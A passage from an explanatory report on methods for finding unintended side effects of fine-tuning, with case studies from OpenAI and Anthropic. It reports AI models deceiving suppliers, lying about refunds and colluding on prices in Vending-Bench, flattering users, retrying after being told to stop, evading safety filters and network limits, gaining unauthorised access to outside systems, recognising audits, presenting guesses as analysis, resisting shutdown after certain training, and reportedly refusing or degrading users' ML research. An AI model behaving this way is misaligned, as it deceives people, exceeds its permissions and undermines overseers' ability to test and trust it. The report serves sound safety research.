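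That is a gain of nine problems out of 50, which falls just short of significance in an unpaired test, so the evidence that GPT-4 had become a better programmer is weak. But it could clearly still program. It had stopped following the prompt's instruction to give code and no other text. That was still a real failure for a company whose software ran the code automatically, although a short program could have fixed it.

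The test on prime numbers had a different flaw. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always said "prime" would have scored 100%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising primes had fallen from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version. The reply added a test on 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

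When Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of primes and composites, accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version recognised about 70% of these composites, so it was not always guessing "prime". The reply's test left out numbers with small factors, which probably made its composites harder to spot. Most of the remaining fall seems to come from the later version ignoring another instruction, to think step by step. The average response shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%.

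## How can changes that nobody thought to test for be found?

A test suite can detect only changes that someone thought to measure. The programming test in the ChatGPT study, for example, would not have shown whether GPT-4 had started adding tables to its travel advice. Writing more tests helps only with failures that someone can imagine, and few people who had trained a model on old bird names would have thought to ask it what the current century was.

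Model diffing compares two models' replies or internal activity to find systematic differences that nobody specified beforehand. Another approach tries to predict side effects from the training data before training begins.

### Comparing replies

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compare two models using only their replies to prompts. They collect one reply from each model to each of 1,000 real user prompts, chosen from WildChat without any particular behaviour in mind. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reads each pair of replies and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".

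A program then replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" count as the same kind of difference. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, which a clustering algorithm uses to group descriptions with similar meanings. Gemini summarises each group as one testable hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers". Finally, the program restores the names and attributes the behaviour to the model named in most of the group's descriptions. The program drops the group if that model is named in less than 65% of them.

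An LLM judge checks the hypotheses. It sees a prompt and both replies in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis is about, and decides which reply shows the behaviour more strongly, or that neither does. Hypotheses that survive this check on the original prompts go on to 500 new ones. Let $J_i(h)$ be 1 if the judge's choice on prompt $i$ matches hypothesis $h$, −1 if the judge picks the other model, and 0 if it picks neither. With $n$ new prompts, the frequency and accuracy of the hypothesis are

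$$f(h)=\frac{|\{i: J_i(h)\neq 0\}|}{n},\qquad \mathrm{acc}(h)=\frac{|\{i: J_i(h)=1\}|}{|\{i: J_i(h)\neq 0\}|}.$$

Frequency measures how often the behaviour appears, and accuracy measures how reliably it identifies the right model when it appears. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance.

The researchers tried the method on a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, a known cause of emergent misalignment. One hypothesis was that the fine-tuned model gives unethical or dangerous advice. It applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%), but it led to the right model every time (an accuracy of 100%). Earlier work combined the two measures into one score, $f(2\,\mathrm{acc}-1)$, which is 0.034 for this hypothesis. A hypothesis that applied to every prompt with 52% accuracy would score 0.04 and rank higher, so it makes sense to report the two measures separately.

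The method also found that the fine-tuned model's replies had become much shorter. That hypothesis had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%, and a direct count confirmed that the average reply had shrunk from 495.8 tokens to 68.1. Shi and colleagues found the same side effect in SmolLM3, but here nobody had set the program to check length.

Kempf and colleagues then compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview of its successor. The preview used more headings and tables and was less conversational, changes that Google had not documented. When they counted with a program, they found that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with LaTeX formulas from 5.2% to 11.1%. The judge had estimated the frequency of the table hypothesis at 11.4%, reasonably close to the real rate.

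### Reading replies with a sparse autoencoder

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, replace much of the LLM's work with a cheaper tool. A language model represents each token internally as a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. These are hard to interpret because many concepts share the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations $x$ as a longer list $a$ that consists almost entirely of zeros, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

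$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}a+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Only a few entries of $a$ can be active at once, so each entry, called a feature, tends to represent one recognisable concept, such as dogs. An LLM labels each feature after seeing some texts that activate it and some that don't.

One method compares two models by passing both sets of replies through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose autoencoder has about 65,000 features. It calculates the share of each model's replies in which each feature appears, and treats the largest gaps as hypotheses about how the models differ. Using an LLM for the whole comparison cost two to eight times as much.

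One comparison was between the text model Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-Next, a version of it fine-tuned to work with images. On ordinary text prompts, LLaVA-Next inserted stray words such as "everybody" and "nobody" 8.6 percentage points more often than Vicuna did. In one case, it followed a polite refusal with a sarcastic remark about the user, which anyone would have been unlikely to write a test for in advance.

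Jiang and colleagues found larger differences with the autoencoder than with an LLM. Kempf and colleagues, who modified both methods, found them about equally accurate but suited to different changes. The LLM reported that the Gemini preview "uses tables", while the autoencoder showed more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. Only the autoencoder explicitly identified the increase in mathematical notation, and only the LLM detected Qwen's shorter replies. The autoencoder would be expected to miss a change in length because it records only whether a feature occurs somewhere in a reply.

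### When the change does not appear in the replies

Neither method found the intended change in a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the WildChat prompts gave the model any occasion to reveal this assumption, and that it rarely did so even on those. The methods did detect shorter and less detailed replies, occasional repetition and more invented facts. These were real side effects, so the comparison was a partial success as a search for unintended changes.

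Rare changes are also easy to miss. If a behaviour appears in one reply in a thousand, a sample of a thousand replies will contain about one example, which is not enough to form a group. A company can improve its chances by using prompts from its own product instead of WildChat. It should also do an A/A run, which compares two sets of replies from the same model, because an LLM asked to list differences between two texts will nearly always list some.

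### Comparing internal features

A change that leaves no trace in a sample of replies may still be visible in the activations. To look for it, researchers use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads both models at once. It produces one list of features for each piece of text and has two decoders, one to reconstruct each model's activations. Suppose $d_j^{\text{ref}}$ and $d_j^{\text{ft}}$ are the decoder weights for feature $j$ in the reference model and the fine-tuned model. The ratio

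$$r_j=\frac{\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|}{\|d_j^{\text{ref}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|}$$

is about 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and close to 1 for one that only the fine-tuned model uses.

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents MNEME, a method that uses a crosscoder to look for side effects without access to the fine-tuning data. MNEME trains the crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text, which yields roughly 100,000 features. It then estimates whether fine-tuning strengthened or weakened each feature. Llama 3.1 70B describes the features in words, and another LLM call reduces each description to a label such as "religion".

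The researchers first applied MNEME to three models that they had trained to lose knowledge useful for making weapons. Such training can also damage knowledge of related subjects, such as ordinary chemistry. MNEME identified the affected MMLU subjects with 92% to 98% accuracy, compared with 47% for random guessing. The researchers then tested whether MNEME could detect harmful behaviour after three other kinds of fine-tuning. The table compares it with GPT-4o, which had to guess the side effects from the subject of the training.

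| Fine-tuning data | MNEME's accuracy (%) | GPT-4o's guess (%) | Random guess (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 68.2 | 27.9 | 49.7 |
| Ten examples of absolute obedience | 82.2 | 37.1 | 48.7 |
| Alpaca, a set of everyday requests | 92.9 | 94.1 | 49.9 |

There is some reason to doubt these figures. Kassem and colleagues give lower ones in their introduction, 50% for insecure code and 85% for harmless data. On insecure code and obedience, MNEME's precision was perfect and its accuracy equalled its recall, which implies that every item in those tests was a real side effect. A method that reported every feature as strengthened would then have scored 100%. On Alpaca, GPT-4o did slightly better than MNEME without looking inside the model, probably because the effect was already well known.

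Crosscoders can also easily miss the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. They learn by reconstructing activations, so most of their features represent whatever is common in ordinary text, and a small change contributes little to the reconstruction. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore reserve some features for the difference between the models and add a penalty for reconstructing that difference badly. They tested this version on ten narrowly trained models by adding each candidate feature to the activations and checking whether the trained behaviour grew stronger. It found a feature that strengthened the behaviour in all ten models, while older crosscoders did so in four to six of them.

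Kassem and colleagues also found a feature that controlled refusals in models trained on harmful advice. Strengthening this feature made the models refuse harmless questions, and weakening it made them answer harmful ones. They conclude that the training had changed how the models refuse, although the training data was about finance, medicine or extreme sports. They also ran the equivalent of an A/A test on model internals by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the features reserved for differences had ratios between 0.49 and 0.51, so the method detected no false differences.

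Such a check is worth repeating because a crosscoder's settings can affect what it appears to find. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy example in which the true number of shared and model-specific factors was known. A gap between shared and model-specific features appeared with 1,024 features for 700 factors and disappeared with 4,096 features for 450. A developer who has the fine-tuning data can also adapt one autoencoder in stages, changing the text and the model separately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this helps show which features come from the fine-tuning itself.

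### Traces of the training data

A much simpler calculation can reveal a surprising amount about a narrowly trained model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 pieces of random web text and subtract the reference model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. They do this for each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer, and average the results:

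$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{ref}}_{i,j}\big),$$

where $h_{i,j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $i$. They then translate $\bar\delta_j$ into the words it most resembles, or add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes. One model had learned to love cats from nothing but sequences of numbers. When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began writing about a "cozy cat coffee".

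To measure how informative these traces are, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. GPT-5 could also send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. Without the traces, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The main criticism of this result comes from Minder and colleagues themselves, who warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistically easy to diagnose. Every document in a typical experiment is about the same subject, such as a false fact about baking cakes, so the model can reduce its training loss by representing that subject all the time, whatever the input. Removing the trace made the models worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting unrelated text. Ordinary chat training,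 which uses varied data, left little or no trace. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the narrow data, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the general topic.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, partly answer this objection with a method that compares the raw scores, or logits, that each model gives to every possible next token. For a token $v$ after text $x$, the change is

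$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

One method records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 web texts, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. It found more relevant words than the activation differences did at every level of dilution tested, including when the training data was mixed with twice as much unrelated text.

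The researchers also tried it on a Llama 3.3 70B model whose trainers had planted 52 biases in it and then taught it to hide them. The model had learned, for instance, to put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. A single pass produced words related to about a third of the biases, among them "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. But the researchers already had the list of biases. An auditor who saw only the word "decimal" would still have to work out that the model had learned to write numbers with decimal places.

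A company checking its own model already knows what it trained the model on, so it learns nothing new from a method that reveals the training topic. It needs to find the habits that the model picked up along with the topic. Kocher and colleagues found one such habit in a model trained on documents about baking and computer code. When they grouped the tokens that tended to rise together, one cluster consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which matched the style of the documents' headings. Such findings are more relevant to collateral drift than correctly guessing the training topic, but they are much rarer.

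### Predicting side effects from the data

Reading the training data is sometimes enough to predict a side effect. Anyone who had read the 30-token answers in SmolLM3's training data could have guessed that the model might start writing short letters. Other side effects are much harder to foresee.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, assembled 6,575 datasets that change a model's behaviour outside their apparent subject. The datasets target eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting as if it were the nineteenth century and recommending academic careers. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to emotions, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

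The researchers showed some of these datasets to 25 machine-learning researchers and asked them to pick the side effect from the list of eight. They excluded four who failed an attention check. The other 21 chose a behaviour that the dataset caused in 63% of 168 trials. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most of the datasets cause several of the behaviours. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86% of the time.

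GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the human researchers, but its lead is smaller than it looks. About two-thirds of the datasets in the study made models more likely to resist shutdown, so giving that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave it when it missed the intended behaviour. If only the behaviour that each dataset was meant to cause counts as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57% and the researchers scored 21%, where chance is 12.5%.

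These percentages do not apply to ordinary training data, because Ye and colleagues looked for datasets whose effects are hard to predict. The task was also easier than the one a developer faces, since the answer was always on a list. When a frontier model had to name four possible side effects without a list, for 19% of the datasets none of its guesses matched the intended one at all.

The side effects seem to come largely from the data rather than the particular model. The researchers selected the datasets for their effect on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, yet 72% of them had the same effect on all five other models tested, which had up to 14 billion. Among the datasets that three LLM auditors all failed to recognise, 53% had the same effect on all five. However, many of the effects are small, and some did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training.

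*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) tries to simulate the training instead of reading the data. The method runs the training examples through the model before fine-tuning and averages the activations at the last token of each example. A multiple of this average is then added to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and its answers serve as a forecast of how it will behave after fine-tuning. This took 10% to 27% as long as fine-tuning. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named a particular favourite before and after training on data that never mentioned it.

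| Favourite | Before training (%) | Forecast (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

Two of the forecasts are close, the one for Reagan is far too low, and the one for New York is in the wrong direction. Even the close ones may make the method look more accurate than it is, because Wang and colleagues tried several multiples and reported the best result. A developer could not know before training which multiple that would be. The method also needs someone to think of the test questions, so it can check for a suspected side effect with little compute, but it can't find one that nobody thought to ask about, such as the one involving pandas.

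### What each approach costs and finds

The approaches need different kinds of access, and this often determines which ones can be used. A company that fine-tunes through a commercial service can compare replies and read its own data, but it usually cannot see activations or full logits.

| Approach | Access needed | Main cost | Changes it finds best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies with an LLM (Kempf and colleagues) | Replies from both models | Replies to 1,500 prompts, and LLM calls for every pair | Length, tone, quality of advice |
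| Comparing replies with an autoencoder (Jiang and colleagues) | Replies from both models | Running one large reader model; two to eight times cheaper than an LLM | Particular words, symbols and formatting |
| Comparing logits (Kocher and colleagues) | Scores for all possible next tokens | 30,000 predictions from each model | Topics and words that the training favoured |
| Averaging activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | Activations of both models | The first few tokens of 10,000 texts, and an LLM to interpret the result | The subject of very narrow training |
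| Crosscoders such as MNEME | Activations of both models | Training on about 200 million tokens, and labelling the features | Concepts that became stronger or weaker, including some that replies rarely show |
| Reading the training data (Ye and colleagues) | The data only | One LLM reading a sample | Side effects that resemble known ones |
| Simulating the training (Wang and colleagues) | The data and the reference model's activations | 10% to 27% of the training time | The direction of a change that someone already suspects |

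Nobody can yet rank these approaches by a common score. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that even two methods for looking inside a model, one based on weight differences and the other on activations, were evaluated with incompatible tests. The inventors of the weight method measured how often it flags prompts that trigger a hidden behaviour, while the inventors of the activation method had an LLM grade a written description of the whole model.

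Comparing replies is the sensible first step for most developers, because it needs the least access and describes changes that users would notice. Each finding can then become an ordinary test. For example, once the comparison had drawn attention to Gemini's tables, a developer could write a short program to count them and rerun it after the next update with almost no effort.

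## What have AI companies found in their own models?

OpenAI and Anthropic have their own models' weights, training data and reward signals, so they could use every known method to compare one version with the next. But in two cases that OpenAI has described in detail, the first sign of a problem was that people thought a model sounded odd.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version. OpenAI said in a short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the software developer Willison (2025) compared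 to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

OpenAI often tests many small changes to its training separately, then combines them in one model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

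A made-up example shows how this can happen. The main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. The frank answer still scores 0.6 points higher after any one change, but the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher after all three, so testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But the measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward had trained the model to earn. A model that has learned to please its raters will do well on those measures.

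Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. The company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to let doubts like the testers' block a release even when the measurements look good.

The testers turned out to be right, but their warning was vague. They worried about tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well, so it is hard to know how many good updates the new rule would hold back.

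### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

The second case also began with complaints. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users found the model overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to count them too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

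No evaluation had flagged the change. An answer that calls a software bug a little goblin can still be correct, polite and in the right format, so tests of those qualities would not catch it. Words like "goblin" may also have been too rare to show up in a comparison of about a thousand replies.

OpenAI didn't find the numbers alarming until GPT-5.4 produced a larger increase. This time its analysts looked at where the creatures appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and for one option, "Nerdy", OpenAI used a system prompt to make the model a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

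The prompt asked for playful language, so it could have caused some of this without any fault in the training. To check, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style unintentionally favoured the answers that mentioned these creatures, which tended to score higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

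This didn't explain the third of mentions that came from users without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so it tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, but from a much lower starting point without the prompt. A rise from 1% to 3% with the prompt would correspond to something like 0.01% to 0.03% without it, which matters little in one conversation but becomes noticeable across all of ChatGPT.

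OpenAI attributes the later growth to a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain creature words, so the model writes those words more often. The company then reuses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on these examples learns the words directly, even if its training never includes the Nerdy prompt or the reward. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

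The goblins show that training a model on its own earlier answers, as InstructReplay does, preserves its bad habits along with its good ones. Anyone who replays saved answers should first check the reference model for unwanted habits.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced how often GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins. The company also removed the reward that favoured these mentions and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress the habit, without changing the model's weights.

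The evidence for this explanation is good, though OpenAI doesn't report the most direct test, repeating the training without the reward. The traffic figures, reward scores, training curves and data search all point to the same cause. GPT-5.5 also provides a rough experiment, because it kept mentioning goblins after the personality was removed, as expected if the training data passed on the habit.

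### Honesty and business skill in Claude

Anthropic described a more serious side effect in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report of test results published with the model. The company says it had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting other AI agents that try to cheat it. It found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and left it out of Opus 4.8. Anthropic gives no figures for how large the contribution was.

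The effect of leaving it out appears in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. The model must find suppliers by email, negotiate prices, manage stock and avoid scams, and its score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs, which runs the test, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.7 and two other recent Claude models had lied about paying refunds, fixed prices with competitors and used their control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other behaviours.

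Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". Opus 4.7 negotiated suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

The table compares the two models on this test and on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. The injection figures are for models that reasoned before acting and had no additional safeguards.

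| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 balance, maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Vending-Bench 2 balance, high effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Successful injections, coding (% of attempts) | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Successful injections, computer use (% of attempts) | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| Successful injections, web browsing (% of attempts) | 40.0 | 31.5 |

At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 earned 73% less than Opus 4.7, but this probably overstates the effect of leaving out the training. Effort controls how much a model reasons before it acts. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, or as Opus 4.8 itself at high effort. A long simulation doesn't fit in a model's working memory, so the software repeatedly condenses earlier events. More reasoning fills the memory faster, and Andon Labs counted more than twice as many of these condensations.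 It hypothesizes that Opus 4.8 therefore lost more of what it had learned about its own business. At high effort the gap was 27%, which may be closer to the effect of the missing training, although the two models also differ in other ways.

It is less clear whether the change also made Opus 4.8 easier to attack. Anthropic connects the missing training to scams and poor negotiation, not to prompt injection. In the computer-use test, with 200 attempts at each of 14 test cases, attackers succeeded at least once in seven cases against Opus 4.8 and in one case against Opus 4.7, which would fit a wider loss of suspicion towards strangers. Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better in the browsing test, but professional attackers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which puts that model at a disadvantage. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the business material.

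The models' reasoning also suggests that leaving out the training did not simply restore the honesty of older models. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude with competitors, it wrote that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". When Opus 4.8 refused, it tended to cite the risk of breaking the rules or of a penalty in the simulation. A test that recorded only whether a model colluded would miss this difference, which matters because a model that refuses to avoid a penalty may well behave differently where it expects none.

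Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.8 card that it was working on training that would improve business skills without the dishonesty. Later models have recovered the skills. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, resisted prompt injection far better than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports attack success rates of 0.5% in computer use and 3.7% in browsing. Opus 5 also earned $11,182 on Vending-Bench 2, a record at the time. But it invented bids from suppliers, broke truces with competitors and ignored refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had already described another new Claude model as a step back towards earlier Claude models.

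Other companies' models have this problem too. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models, each from a different company, deceived suppliers, though none colluded with competitors. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and earned the most, $14,428. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and earned $9,235, less than Opus 5 did.

One explanation is that models associate hard bargaining with dishonesty, just as Hahm and colleagues' invented characters linked unrelated behaviours. A simpler one is that lying to suppliers makes money and the simulation scores only money, so any training that rewards success there will also reward lying. The first explanation would call for training examples of traders who are both shrewd and honest, and the second for a different reward.

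### An audit by other models

Anthropic's broadest search for unexpected behaviour before a release is an automated audit in which one model investigates another. The company has written about 1,300 scenarios, mostly by hand. They include attempts at misuse, opportunities for the tested model to misbehave, routine work and open-ended exploration. In each scenario, an investigator model plays the user. It can also write the system prompt, invent tools and their results, write text as if the tested model had said it, or go back and try a different approach. Some scenarios give the tested model real tools on an isolated computer.

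A separate judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen measures. In the audit of Opus 4.8, two investigators worked through every scenario, for a total of about 2,600 investigations of each model tested. One investigator was Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and the other was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic reports that the two generally agreed, and that the choice of investigator never reversed a significant difference between two tested models.

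Several of the measures in Anthropic's audits are relevant to unintended changes from fine-tuning, including overrefusal, sycophancy, warmth, loss of character in very long conversations, and how often a model ignores explicit constraints. Opus 4.8 did clearly better than Opus 4.7 on both overrefusal and obeying constraints. Anthropic found that Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8, even though it had the best overall alignment scores of the models compared. In a later audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour.

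The audit uses "constraint" more narrowly than IFEval does. It checks whether models ignore limits on their actions, such as an instruction not to use a certain tool. A model that stopped writing in lowercase when told to, or began to answer letters in one sentence, could still score well. The audit also compares finished products that differ in many parts of their training, so a lower score doesn't show which part caused it.

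Because the investigator improvises, it can follow up on an odd reply, which isn't possible with a fixed list of prompts. But two models in the same scenario soon receive different messages, so the comparison is less precise than if both had received identical prompts. Anthropic compensates by running many investigations.

Even the audit's 2,600 investigations can miss rare faults. When Anthropic monitored its employees' use of Opus 4.8, it found that the model sometimes retried requests after being told not to, reasoning that stopping would waste good results, though the company describes such cases as rare. For Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies. These rates don't carry over directly to the audit, whose scenarios deliberately provoke misbehaviour, but ordinary use evidently brings out behaviour that is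 hard to write scenarios for.

People who tried the models before release noticed other problems. Some reported that Opus 4.8 stopped work to ask unnecessary questions or told them to go to bed, a fault few people would have thought to test for. Early users of Opus 5 told Anthropic that it occasionally switched languages briefly, did less than they had asked, and could be condescending. The audit confirmed a slight increase in condescension.

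Anthropic also reviews what a model does during reinforcement learning. For Opus 5, other Claude models summarised about 1.5 million training episodes, and people checked the noteworthy findings. In one episode, the model had to estimate how likely a program was to compile. It settled on 0.85 several times in its private reasoning, then answered 0.82 without explanation. More often, it presented a guess as the result of careful analysis. Both behaviours would have been hard to notice from the answers alone.

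### Can a model recognise the audit?

An audit is informative only if models behave in it as they would in ordinary use. To test whether Opus 4.8 could tell an audit from ordinary use, Anthropic asked it to rate how likely various conversations were to be artificial. It easily distinguished fully simulated conversations from real sessions, but had more trouble with those that began from real work on an isolated computer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Opus 4.8 could tell real tasks from synthetic copies of them with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7.

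Comparing releases is harder if models behave better when they recognise a test, because training that made a model better at spotting tests would raise its scores without changing its behaviour towards users. Anthropic is somewhat reassured by an experiment in which it suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test and saw only modest changes in behaviour. Opus 5 less often voiced a suspicion that it was being tested than Opus 4.8 did, but the company doesn't know why. Opus 5 may have had fewer suspicions or just written fewer of them down.

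Outside critics have also objected that Claude models do much of the checking of other Claude models. These models share much of their training, so they may share blind spots that agreement between two Claude investigators does little to rule out. Tests with Petri, a public tool that works in a similar way, partly address this objection. The UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit Meridian Labs used Petri on 346 scenarios, with judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Opus 4.8 did best among publicly available models on nearly all of the six measures. However, the six did not include overrefusal or obedience to constraints, which are two of the measures that matter most for drift.

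Real incidents gave the clearest evidence of the audit's limits. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Its tests, including the audit's 1,300 scenarios, had never covered an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. The company searched the training and found no single cause, so the incidents may not be side effects of any particular fine-tuning.

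Opus 5 is a milder example. It had Anthropic's best audit scores at its release, yet it deceived suppliers in the Vending-Bench simulation. These results can both be true because the audit averages over many kinds of situations, while Vending-Bench tests one kind over a simulated year. A company that wanted to use Opus 5 as a purchasing agent would learn more from the Vending-Bench result.

### What the companies leave out

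Companies chose which of these cases to describe, so the cases don't show how often training has side effects of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of the accounts, and practice may differ at Google, Meta and Chinese developers. Outsiders sometimes find changes that a company hasn't announced, as Kempf and colleagues did with the extra tables in a preview of Google's Gemini. OpenAI has admitted that it communicated poorly about the GPT-4o update. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail.

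Outsiders also cannot check the published accounts, because neither company has released the versions of its model from immediately before and after the training in question. OpenAI gives no measurement of sycophancy in GPT-4o before or after the update, so readers cannot tell how large the change was.

Anthropic has been unusually open about what it leaves out of its system cards. It asks a Claude model to compare a draft of each card's alignment section with internal discussions, and it publishes the request. In the request, Anthropic explains that it doesn't want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing its models, or publish claims it hasn't substantiated. These reasons are understandable, but the first could cover almost any detail of how a company trains a model.

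The model that reviewed the Opus 5 card judged that the draft understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft in response. The card's section on early users now describes this behavior, including the "theatrical retractions", but gives no rate to compare with the next model's.

*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a dispute from November 2026 over complaints that Claude models were working against users' machine-learning research. One developer had built a tool to send such work to other companies' models. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to excessive caution. A spokesperson denied that the company degrades answers about AI research when serving the model, but said that the training of Claude Fable 5.2 had limited some research skills, such as work on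 kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips.

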